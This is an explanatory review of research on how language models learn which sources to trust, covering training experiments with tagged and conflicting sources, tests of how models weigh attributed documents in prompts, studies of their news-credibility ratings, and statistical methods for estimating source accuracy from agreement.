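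The hardest result to explain involves a third tag, which the model first saw in the second stage. The model did better on questions about names when the definitions carried this new tag than when they carried the reliable one. If it had learned to rely on sources in proportion to their record, a source with a perfect record should have done better than an unknown one. The researchers say they are unsure why it didn't. When they combined the two stages into one, the reliable tag did better than the new one. The two-stage result suggests that much of what the model learned in the first stage was to discount the unreliable tag, though that does not explain why the reliable tag did worse than the new one.

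Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size. One likely reason is that the model must already know the facts that determine whether a definition fits, such as that Socrates did not live in the UK. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in larger GPT-Neo models and Llama 2 7B, and with questions about films and books. Their results are less clear for T5-3B, which has a different architecture. In two-stage training, it showed the effect with the questions about people but apparently not with those about films and books.

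Two further experiments show that the effect doesn't require earlier training on language. In one, a small transformer trained from scratch learned aliases for the numbers 0 to 99 and answered whether an alias's number was in a list. The effect was weak but statistically very clear over 50 runs. The other experiment reproduced the effect in an image-recognition network, with patterns of pixels as tags.

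### Gradient alignment and selective retrieval

Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss two possible mechanisms, which could both be at work. One concerns gradients. The gradient of a document's loss gives the slope of that loss with respect to each weight in the network. In plain gradient descent, a training step on a definition moves the weights a small distance against the definition's gradient, *g*ᴰ. If ε is the step size and *g*ᑫ is the gradient for a related question, then to a first approximation

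change in the question's loss ≈ −ε (*g*ᴰ · *g*ᑫ).

When the gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is large and positive, and a step that makes the definition more likely also makes the right answer more likely. On this hypothesis, the first stage moves the network to weights at which the gradients of reliable-tag definitions align well with those of their questions, and the same is then true for definitions of new aliases that carry the tag.

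The measurements partly support this hypothesis. Between the first and second stages, the researchers computed gradients for the new people and found that those of definitions and questions were more closely aligned for the reliable tag. But the squared distance between the gradients was similar or larger for that tag, probably because the gradients themselves were larger. The hypothesis also predicts that the effect weakens as batch size, the number of documents in each training step, increases, because theory suggests that small batches favour weights at which gradients agree. Larger batches did weaken the effect, and it practically vanished when each step used all the data. But accuracy also fell on every kind of question, so the cause is uncertain.

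Alignment is also close to a restatement of the finding. If a step on one definition improves the related answers more than a step on another does, the formula already implies a larger dot product for the first. This doesn't explain why the first stage of training produces that alignment, which the researchers say remains unclear.

The other hypothesis, selective retrieval, is that the difference arises when the network answers questions. The network might store definitions slightly differently depending on which of the two tags they have. During the first stage, it would learn to draw on definitions with the reliable tag when answering questions, because these help. It would then store new definitions like the old ones with the same tag, and use or ignore them depending on that tag.

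To test this, the researchers trained linear probes to predict which tag an alias's definition had carried, using the network's activations on a question about that alias. The probes did no better than guessing with the standard word order, even though the effect was present, but they succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The network therefore probably doesn't work by recalling an alias's tag and then deciding whether to believe the definition. In a July 2024 post with the same title as the paper, Krasheninnikov calls this retrieval hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated".

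A network could also have learned that one tag means "is" and the other means "is not". This is plausible because a source that is always wrong works more like a negation than like a careless newspaper. It could explain how the model might interpret a tagged sentence, but not why training on that sentence would change answers about an alias when the tag is absent. The researchers also tried the literal phrases "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage. The model internalized the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements on questions about names, but not on questions about attributes such as nationality.

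Whichever mechanism is right, the failed probes suggest that in the standard version the model did not store statements in the form "xyz is Cleopatra, according to a good source". The source's track record seems to have affected how much the model learned from a statement, but a linear probe could not find a link to the source afterwards.

### Two news sites that disagree

In the alias experiment, no two sources contradicted each other about the same person. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested sources that did. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot's task. They then fine-tuned the largest base version of GPT-3 on these descriptions.

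For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions that named no source and agreed with either TechNews or BusinessNews. Berglund and colleagues call these descriptions the experiment's "demonstrations" and define a source's reliability as the share of demonstrations that match it. They then tested the model on the other 20 chatbots, for which the training data contained only the two conflicting claims, and recorded how often it gave the task TechNews had reported.

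| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews (standard deviation over five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% (2) |
| 90% | 10% | 100% (0) |
| 75% | 25% | 92% (6) |
| 50% | 50% | 60% (7) |

The model applied what it had learned about the sources to chatbots about which it had no independent evidence. If the test takes only the most likely answer, a model that gives a claim a probability of 0.75 will choose it every time, so the 92% in the third row doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied too heavily on TechNews. The 60% in the last row shows a slight preference for TechNews when neither source had the better record. This may be chance, or GPT-3 may already have associated the name TechNews with better information about chatbots.

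These percentages are much more impressive than the small gap in the alias experiment, but the task was easier because the model only had to state what a chatbot does. In the paper's other experiments, models had to act on a description, for example by answering in German as a certain chatbot would. Berglund and colleagues tried this harder task with sources of different reliability, and the early results were inconclusive.

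The demonstrations also restated one source's claim, whereas the answers in the alias experiment never repeated a definition. GPT-3 could therefore have learned that text without a named source usually agrees with TechNews, and continued such text to match. This pattern helps predict the next token, but a model can learn it without representing TechNews as correct.

### Newspapers against novels

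Both experiments established the sources' track records during fine-tuning. A model might already have learned to use marks of quality in ordinary training text, such as a formal style or correct spelling. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, looked for such preferences from models' original training.

The researchers invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each, which differed on date and place of birth, university, subject and employer. One version appeared in five texts of one style and the other in five texts of another, so both were equally frequent. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on these texts, the researchers gave it pairs of short, conflicting statements and counted how often it assigned the higher probability to the statement that agreed with the biography in a given style. A score of 50% means the model preferred neither style.

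| Comparison | Average preference for the style named first (%) | Range over the five attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9 | 55.0–80.1 |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8 | 53.4–75.5 |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7 | 52.5–77.6 |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1 | 54.3–76.0 |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3 | 48.3–55.5 |
| Social media or novel | 50.2 | 45.8–54.7 |
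| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5 | 48.1–74.5 |

The model preferred formal text to informal text, and correct spelling to poor spelling. It still preferred newspapers to novels (64.8%) when Li and colleagues wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so it wasn't simply favouring statements that resembled the test. Three other models, two of them Chinese, also preferred newspapers to social media and correct spelling to poor spelling. Their preference for newspapers ranged from 57.2% to 77.3%, and in Pythia models it increased with size.

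The averages depend a good deal on dates of birth, which produced the highest score in every comparison with a clear winner. Without them, the preference for correct spelling falls from 59.5% to 55.7%. A simpler possible explanation than credibility is that some styles make facts harder to learn. One of the novel-style texts, for example, opens with "Once upon a time" and has the city of Paris give birth to its subject. Li and colleagues found that models learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles even when the texts did not conflict, which fits either explanation.

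Their own hypothesis is that models detect which features are associated with texts that agree with the rest of the data, and learn more readily from texts with those features. To test this, they tried to create a preference between two groups of invented newspapers. Some biographies opened with "According to" and the name of a newspaper from one of the groups. For one set of people, they added biographies that named no source and varied how many of these agreed with each group. To test for a preference, they used another set of people who each had only two biographies, one from each group.

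When the plain biographies were evenly split, the model showed almost no preference. The more uneven the split, the more the model favoured the newspapers that the majority supported. This preference grew gradually and levelled off at about the tenth pass through the data. A similar preference emerged when the sources differed only in whether a fictitious publication's volume number was below or above 1,000. No single word marked the better source in that version, so the model had to learn a rule about numbers.

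Li and colleagues could also undo the original preference for newspaper style over novel style by changing how many plain biographies supported each version. The preference disappeared when equal numbers supported the two versions, and it reversed when nine times as many supported the novel-style version. Agreement with other text can therefore override style. The preference for formal text could plausibly have come from agreement originally, but the experiment changed only the fine-tuning data, so it cannot show what happened during the original training.

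The network's internal representations of newspapers from the same group moved closer together when the newspaper's name came at the start of the biography, but the groups did not separate when the name came at the end. This fits the result on word order in the alias experiment. These models process text from left to right, so an attribution at the end cannot influence how the network represents the words before it. Much real text puts the attribution last, as in "..., according to the CDC", so this way of learning may be less effective there.

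### Reliability or agreement

These results could mean that a model has learned how reliable each source is, or that it has learned that certain surface features accompany statements repeated elsewhere in the data.

The results with tags and invented newspapers support the idea that the model learns each source's record of accuracy. A tag is a random string with no authority of its own, so the model could only have learned its significance from whether earlier statements with that tag were accurate. It then applied this to statements about new people when answering questions that mentioned no source. This meets part of the test for the reliability claim. The other part is whether the model still relies on an accurate source when a less accurate one repeats the contrary more often. None of the three papers reports testing this on new claims, since competing claims appeared equally often in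 Berglund's and Li's tests, and the new definitions in the alias experiment had no competitors.

Models also readily adopted other cues, which supports the view that they judge sources by surface features. A volume number above 1,000 worked as well in principle as a newspaper's name, and models trusted misspelled texts less even when they were otherwise no less accurate. Human readers use such cues too, often sensibly. But anyone who can write false statements in good formal prose can mislead a model that relies on them, at least until the model has evidence about that writer's record.

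Both readings face a deeper difficulty, which is that in all three papers a reliable source is one that agrees with other training text. The chatbots and biographies were invented, so the only facts about them were what the other documents said. Suppose the diaries in the railway example were replaced by tourist leaflets that copied the travel blog. The blog would then predict the other documents better than the archive would, and a model would lower its loss by relying on the blog. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make a poor source look consistent in this way.

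The alias experiment comes closest to separating accuracy from repetition, because "Queen" supports the definition "xyz is Cleopatra" without repeating it. It does so only for a reader who knows who Cleopatra was. Berglund and Li used supporting texts that repeated the disputed claims. A stronger test would use two sources that disagree. Most documents would repeat one source's claims, but measurements or calculations elsewhere in the data would come out right only if the other source were correct. If a model then relied on the second source for new claims, it would be tracking more than what most documents say.

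### Larger models and real training text

All three papers mainly used fine-tuning on small artificial data sets, often with many passes over the same documents. The alias experiment used 20 passes in its first stage and 10 in its second. In the original training of a large model, most documents appear only once or a few times, and each source makes claims about thousands of subjects with varying accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list their use of toy data as a limitation and call for tests on the kind of text that real models learn from. The tag effect and the newspaper preference both grew with model size, which gives some reason to expect stronger effects in today's much larger models, but doesn't show whether those models would judge sources more accurately.

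Later work has addressed related questions. Some researchers have attached web addresses and other real source labels to training text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) studies contradictory mathematics corpora. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a network's activations hold information about when it learned something. Researchers fine-tuned a model in six successive stages and then examined its activations on test prompts. The average activations for the six stages lay along a straight line in the order of training.

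That study concerns recency, not reliability, but it shows that a network can keep a linear trace of the circumstances in which it learned about something. The probes' failure to find a trace of the tags in the alias experiment may therefore be particular to that set-up, as their success with a different word order also suggests. Probes could also help to determine whether large models retain such a trace of the websites and publications behind their knowledge.

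## How models weigh sources placed in the prompt

The experiments with tags and invented newspapers tested what a model learned from documents during training. Chatbots also use documents that a search tool places in the prompt. When the prompt names each source, the model can compare the documents without having memorized who made which claim. But to weigh them sensibly, it needs some estimate of how reliable different kinds of source are, which it must have learned in training.

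### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, looked for such estimates in 13 openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables that described the same person, building, event or other entity and differed in only one entry. In one example, a table from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights lists Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, and a table without a source lists it as 14 August 1987. The tables are followed by a question about her date of birth, with the two dates as answers A and B.

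The researchers recorded the probabilities of the two answer letters, rescaled so that they add up to 1, and compared them with the probabilities for the same tables without any mention of sources:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources).

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5 at first, and 0.7 once A comes from a registry and B from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of tables. They showed the models every pair in both orders, because many of the models strongly favoured one position.

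Sarah Kim and Silverbine Heights are fictional, so a model could not answer from what it had learned about them in training. Without source labels, the models chose the original and altered entries about equally often, so neither version had an advantage before the labels were added. The source names are also fictional, because a real newspaper has a reputation, a readership and often a political leaning, whereas "Melvidra News Press" indicates only that the source is a newspaper. Because Sarah Kim has no true date of birth, the experiment can show which type of source a model favours, but not whether favouring it makes the model's answers more accurate.

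All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". The overall ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Eleven models placed both types of institution above both types of individual. With a reworded instruction, nine models did, and the overall ranking stayed the same.

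The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. When the researchers presented the circulation figures as article ID numbers, the preference disappeared, so the models were not just choosing the larger number. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

In another version, the models could also answer "Can't be answered", which is the sensible reply when two tables conflict and neither has a source. Only two models ever gave this option an average probability above 50%, and most gave it far less. The ranking of sources stayed largely the same.

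### Repeating a claim

The alias and news-site experiments did not show whether a model keeps relying on a more reliable source when a less reliable one repeats the opposite claim more often. Schuster and colleagues tested this by putting conflicting claims from a government agency and social media users in the prompt.

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in source preference (percentage points) | Answer the models then favoured |
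|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 | Social media |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 | Government |

A second report of the same date is further evidence for it only if it comes independently from another user. The models, however, responded mainly to how many times the table appeared. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect, and when the table appeared twice, attributing the second copy to another user added only about four points. A repeated table with no source could also outweigh a sourced table that appeared once.

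This is evidence against the reliability claim, at least for documents in a prompt. It isn't decisive, because the models had no track record for these sources and could judge them only by type. Next-token prediction may itself encourage models to favor repeated information. A name or date that has appeared twice in a document is likely to appear again, whether or not it is correct, so copying it lowers the loss.

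Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking, although it did for the largest Llama model. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with and without a repeated table, and told it to consider credibility. In conflicts between an agency and a table without a source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, while the preference for the agency fell only from 29.6 to 21.5. The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to source types not included in the training.

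### Encyclopedias against fan fiction

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), short for Synthetic Media Literacy Test, combines invented facts with the names of real websites. It divides sources into three classes. Trustworthy sources, such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and *The New York Times*, have editors who review their factual claims. Potentially trustworthy sources, such as forums and blogs, mix information with jokes, anecdotes and propaganda. Objectively untrustworthy sources are either fiction or unattributed.

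GPT-4o wrote the test documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, imitating the style of each site. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a fan fiction story remembers it as $9.5 billion. The prompts contained a web address for every document, irrelevant web pages as distractors, and instructions to evaluate the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

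There were three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contained the answer to a question, and the correct response was "I don't know". In the second, a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. In the third, the two documents contained different facts about the same subject, and the model had to write a summary without using the unreliable one. The table gives failure rates in percent when the unreliable document was rambling, conspiratorial and of unknown origin. In the last two columns, the reliable source was *Britannica*.

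| Model | Answered from the unknown source alone | Wrong or no answer when *Britannica* disagreed | Used the unknown source in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0 | 15.7 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2 | 32.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 11.2 | 20.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.2 | 14.0 | 32.0 |
| o3-mini | 99.7 | 3.2 | 17.0 |
| o4-mini | 99.7 | 2.7 | 26.8 |
| o3 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 42.2 |
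| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 2.7 | 8.0 |

The last four models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which helped most when the sources contradicted each other. Larger models were not consistently better. Gemma 3 27B did little better overall than the 4B version, and Llama 3.3 70B was arguably worse than Llama 3.1 8B at resolving contradictions.

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose *Britannica* when the documents disagreed, so it could distinguish the two sources. But when only the unknown document had an answer, o3 gave that answer every time, and it used the unknown document in 42% of summaries. It seems to have used reliability mainly to choose between conflicting claims, but a source's poor record should also lower confidence in claims that nobody contradicts.

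The first column is probably the weakest evidence. Models were instructed to discard "less trustworthy" sources, but no other document covered the subject, and the question could reasonably be read as asking what the document said. These objections apply less to the summaries, where a better source was available and the task called for a factual text.

Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a site that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. They inserted a trivial detail, such as the colour of a politician's shirt, into both articles and made the two versions disagree. Models failed more often than they had on average with the synthetic documents. The failure rate rose from 32% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 20% to 29% for GPT-4o. The real articles were closer to each other in style than the synthetic ones,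 so some of the earlier success may have come from recognising style and not from knowing the websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate rose from 9% to 24%, but this included "I don't know" answers, which it gave in 22% of all cases, so it seldom gave the unreliable site's answer.

The newest models in these tests date from April 2025, and several generations have followed, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

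### How models rate news outlets

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked nine models directly how credible news sites are. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and most were released in 2024. The researchers gave each model only the web addresses of 7,523 sites and asked for ratings between 0 and 1. On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other and 0.50 with a combined expert rating.

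The models therefore agreed with one another much more than with the experts. They may have learned the same reputations from similar web text, and a source's reputation can differ from its record of accuracy. Some errors were simpler, as when five of the nine models mistook the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has the same initials.

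Agreement with experts can be closer for better-known outlets. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) found consistently high agreement for three models on 47 American and German outlets. They also considered whether the models had seen the expert ratings in training. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, named a rating organisation or survey in 1.8% of its explanations. A model that has read a published rating can repeat it without learning anything from the outlet's own record, so agreement with experts is only limited support for the claim that predicting text teaches a model which sources are reliable.

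Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the text of 2,302 news homepages, so the models could judge the writing as well as the name. The models labelled as unreliable between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, considers unreliable. They agreed with NewsGuard less often on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini labelled 33% of those unreliable. The models had the most difficulty with sites that another organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, rates as medium. GPT-4o mini called 75% of them unreliable, and Gemini 1.5 Flash about half.

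All three studies found a political skew in the models' ratings, either of American outlets or of mainly English-language samples. Yang and Menczer report that every model's default ratings favoured liberal outlets relative to the experts' ratings. In Loru and colleagues' sample, the models misclassified reliable right-leaning sites as unreliable substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Neves and colleagues compared the models' ratings with opinion surveys and found that the ratings of American outlets were closest to centre-left opinion, while the German results were more mixed.

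These studies can't determine where the skew comes from. A model might have learned a political preference from its training text or its post-training. Or it might have little information about a particular site and use the site's politics as a rough guide to its reliability. If right-leaning sites in the training text were unreliable more often than others, this would make the model's guesses more accurate on average but cause it to misjudge the reliable right-leaning sites. The experts' standards are also open to dispute. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of eight outlets in models that process both images and text, treats agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check only as agreement with one professional standard.

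Yang and Menczer also told the models to identify as a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent. The ratings shifted towards outlets that matched the assigned party. They agreed most with the experts' ratings when the model was an Independent, even more than when it had no role. This supports the speaker claim. A model's default rating may also be just one of several it can produce, and not necessarily the most accurate.

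### Rating a source and discounting it

A model can rate a source correctly and still rely on it too much. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that every model they tested could identify its better sources when asked separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written plan for one summary described a fan fiction story as creative writing, to be used only if another source supported it. The finished summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story.

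Schuster and colleagues measured the difference more systematically. They asked their 13 models which of two sources was more credible, without showing them conflicting tables. Across 15 kinds of comparison, this gave 195 cases. In 139, the model's stated preference favored the same source as its choices between tables and was significantly stronger. In 38, it significantly favored the other source.

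*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch. Twelve models chose between news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and also compared the outlets directly. Agreement between the two rankings varied widely. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but favoured those with more when choosing stories.

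The models' choices depended on the subject. When recommending papers for a seminar, they chose *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Varying the choice by subject is closer to judging a source's accuracy on each topic than applying a single ranking would be, although a model could learn which subjects a journal covers without learning how accurate it is. Khan and colleagues found that simple prompts could shift the models' preferences between sellers on Amazon, but that telling models to disregard their existing preferences between sources was largely ineffective. An unreliable source can also influence a model that has been told to discard it.

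A model's stated ratings of sources can make it look better at handling them than it is. In the studies of authorship, the models' answers instead understated what a probe could find in the activations. In both cases, asking a model about a source is a poor way to find out how the source affects its output.

Prompting a model to rate its sources before it answers might narrow the gap. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that reasoning models did better because they could use their own written judgements, though imperfectly. In a preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b assessed the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, too small a change to show that the extra step helped.

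### Missing comparisons with base models

The models in these source-choice and rating experiments had all gone through post-training, so the results don't show what next-token prediction alone taught them. Human raters may have rewarded answers that relied on official sources, which would strengthen a preference for government agencies. Developers may also have rewarded models for answering from the documents in the prompt, which could explain why so many models repeated a claim from the only document that addressed the question.

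The closest comparison comes from Khan and colleagues, who tested two models built from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek had trained the other on reasoning text from its R1 model. The two models' source preferences differed markedly, so post-training can change such preferences a good deal. However, models from different companies ranked sources similarly whenever their preferences were strong. Khan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the companies trained on some of the same web text. Without results for the base model, we can't tell whether it had strong preferences, or which of the two Llama versions stayed closer to the base model's preferences.

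Ahdritz and Kleiman doubt that the original training teaches much about sources beyond style. The training documents usually come without information about their origin, and a model rarely sees two documents on the same subject together. In the alias experiment, however, next-token training on a small, artificial data set taught a model more than style. The formality study found a preference for newspapers even in Pythia base models, but it varied the style of the text, not a label in the prompt.

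Schuster and colleagues' method needs only the probabilities of two answer letters, so researchers could apply it to the base versions of the same models, with a few solved examples in the prompt to establish the format. If the base versions already favoured agencies over social media users, post-training would not be needed to explain the ranking. The same test would show whether a second copy of a table also swayed them.

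## What agreement and conflict between sources can reveal

When sources contradict each other and there is no answer key, a learner can still get information about which are right from how often each pair agrees. Statisticians have worked out how much a learner can recover this way, and under what assumptions. Their results also limit what a language model could learn about reliability just by comparing texts.

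### Truth as a shared cause

Suppose ten sources answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The right answer is "yes" half the time, each source gets 10% of the questions wrong, and the sources make their errors independently. Each source's answers, taken alone, look like 1,000 coin flips and take 1,000 bits to store, so storing all ten sets separately takes 10,000 bits.

It is cheaper to store one list of correct answers and then record where each source departs from it. The list takes 1,000 bits. Recording whether a source departs from it on a given question takes, on average,

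−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits.

For 10,000 answers this comes to 4,690 bits, so the total is 5,690. The true minimum is about three bits lower, because the ten answers to a question are almost always enough to identify the correct one. These figures are also losses, since a model that gives a text the probability *P* can compress it to about −log₂ *P* bits.

The saving requires several sources that address the same questions. With only one source, the list and the departures would take 1,469 bits instead of 1,000. The saving also disappears if every source guesses at random, or if a fact appears in one document and affects no other.

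For a model that reads the sources one after another, the calculation is the same as in the knuckle example, with the correct answer in place of the source's identity. Each source's answer to a question takes fewer bits to encode, on average, than the one before. A model can therefore lower its loss by representing the facts that many writers describe. But the shared list doesn't have to be true. If all ten sources had learned their answers from the same faulty textbook, the best list to store would be the textbook's.

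### The majority and its limits

The simplest way to guess the shared answer is to take a majority vote. Condorcet published a theorem about this in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being correct, and that voters are correct or incorrect independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

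Sources that never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they may have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Suppose the available evidence is sound on 90% of questions and misleading on the rest. Each source has an 80% chance of being right when the evidence is sound and a 30% chance when it is misleading, so it is right 75% of the time overall. Yet the majority of a million sources would be right on only 90% of the questions, because it would almost certainly be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

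The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the theorem's two assumptions. Errors are independent only after one accounts for their common causes, but some of those causes are circumstances in which most people are wrong. The encyclopedia therefore rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible and defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

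A majority vote also ignores differences in accuracy between sources. Take three independent sources with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their majority is right 87.6% of the time, which is worse than the best source alone. The best rule weights each source's vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its accuracy. Here the first source outweighs the other two combined, so the rule always follows it. To improve on counting votes, a learner has to estimate the accuracies.

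### Estimating accuracy without labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response may be unavailable. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, explain the usual procedure, which starts with a guess at the true answers, often the majority's, and estimates each source's error rates as if the guess were correct. It then uses those error rates to make a better guess, giving more weight to accurate sources, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

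In the example with three sources, comparing each source with the majority gives first estimates of 0.88, 0.86 and 0.70. These rank the sources correctly, but the estimate for the weakest is much too high because its own vote helped decide the majority. Further rounds slowly bring the estimates to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". Parisi and colleagues are less confident, because a poor initial guess can lead the method to a solution that is not the best one, even though no small change would improve it.

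There is also a direct formula for three sources. Write +1 for "true" and −1 for "false", and let *b* be twice a source's accuracy minus one. Then *b* is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. The three sources have *b* values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. If true and false are equally common and the errors are independent, the correlation between two sources is the product of their *b* values.

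| Sources | How often they agree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 58% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 2 and 3 | 56% | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |

A learner can calculate these correlations from the text alone, by counting agreements. Multiplying the two that involve source 1 and dividing by the third removes the other sources:

*b*₁² = (*b*₁*b*₂ × *b*₁*b*₃) ÷ *b*₂*b*₃ = 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64.

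So *b*₁ is 0.8, and source 1 has an accuracy of 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.6 for the others. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to combine unreliable labelling rules when preparing training data. With more than three sources, it applies the formula to every suitable group of three and takes the mean or median.

Parisi and colleagues rank any number of sources at once. If the sources' errors are independent, one number per source is enough to account for the covariance between every pair, and ordering the sources by these numbers ranks them. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) uses an extension of this method to look for new particles in collider data, and also assumes that errors are independent once the true label is known.

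These methods show that agreement between texts contains information about accuracy, but not that a language model uses this information. A model's task is also harder, because it has to identify which passages in millions of documents answer the same question.

### Exchanging true and false

The equation *b*₁² = 0.64 has a second solution, −0.8. It corresponds to a world in which every answer that seemed true is false, and the three sources have accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. In general, swapping true and false and replacing each accuracy *p* with 1 − *p* leaves the probability of every possible text unchanged. The two descriptions therefore predict the text equally well, and neither more text of this kind nor a lower loss can distinguish them. Fu and colleagues say that their method finds accuracies only "up to sign". The same ambiguity affects probes trained without labels.

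Agreement and disagreement already show which sources tend to be on the same side, so the only choice left is which side to trust across the whole set of questions. A single trustworthy label would usually settle this, if it concerned a question on which the sources left little doubt about their shared answer. But reliability depends on the topic, so a label for a question about orbits may not show which side is right about diets.

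### When one source copies another

Now suppose source 3 copies source 2 instead of giving its own answers. The two always agree, so their correlation is 1, and each has a correlation of 0.48 with source 1. The formula gives *b*₁² = 0.48 × 0.48 ÷ 1 = 0.23 and *b*₂² = 0.48 × 1 ÷ 0.48 = 1.

| Source | Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 2 (copied) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
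| 3 (the copy) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The formula rates the copied source as infallible and the best source as the worst. No other method could correct this from the answers alone, because two infallible sources and one with an accuracy of 0.74 would produce the same pattern.

A fourth source can expose the problem. If it is independent and has an accuracy of 0.7, the formula gives source 1 an accuracy of 0.9 when applied to sources 1, 2 and 4, but 0.74 when applied to sources 1, 2 and 3. Because these estimates differ, at least two of the sources must share errors. Parisi and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a "cartel" of sources aims at a common target instead of the truth. One number per source is then not enough to explain the covariances, because the cartel adds a second pattern to them. Their method for combining the sources' answers can tolerate a small enough cartel even if its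 members are unknown.

But a discrepancy doesn't show which sources share errors. In the example with four sources, the same answers could come from a world in which 2 and 3 are infallible and 1 and 4 share errors. A learner needs other evidence to recognise the copy, such as identical wording or the same unusual misspelling. Web text often has such evidence, though paraphrasing removes much of it. A model may not use this evidence even when it is available. When Schuster and colleagues showed models the same table twice, it made little difference whether one user or two had posted the copies.

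### What could break the tie

Fu et al. and Parisi et al. both choose between the two solutions by assuming that sources generally do better than chance. This is plausible for text as a whole, since even someone who lies about vaccines usually gets the names of cities and months right. It is less safe for a single subject where a misconception is popular, and a model's ability to tell truth from common opinion matters most on such subjects.

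Logical consistency alone cannot show which statements are true and which are false. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and they still do if "true" and "false" are swapped. That swap does break the rule for "and", because "A and B" is true only if both parts are true but false if either is false. But if "and" and "or" are swapped as well, every rule of elementary logic still holds. To use consistency to distinguish true from false, a learner needs other evidence of what "and" means, perhaps from recipes or shopping lists.

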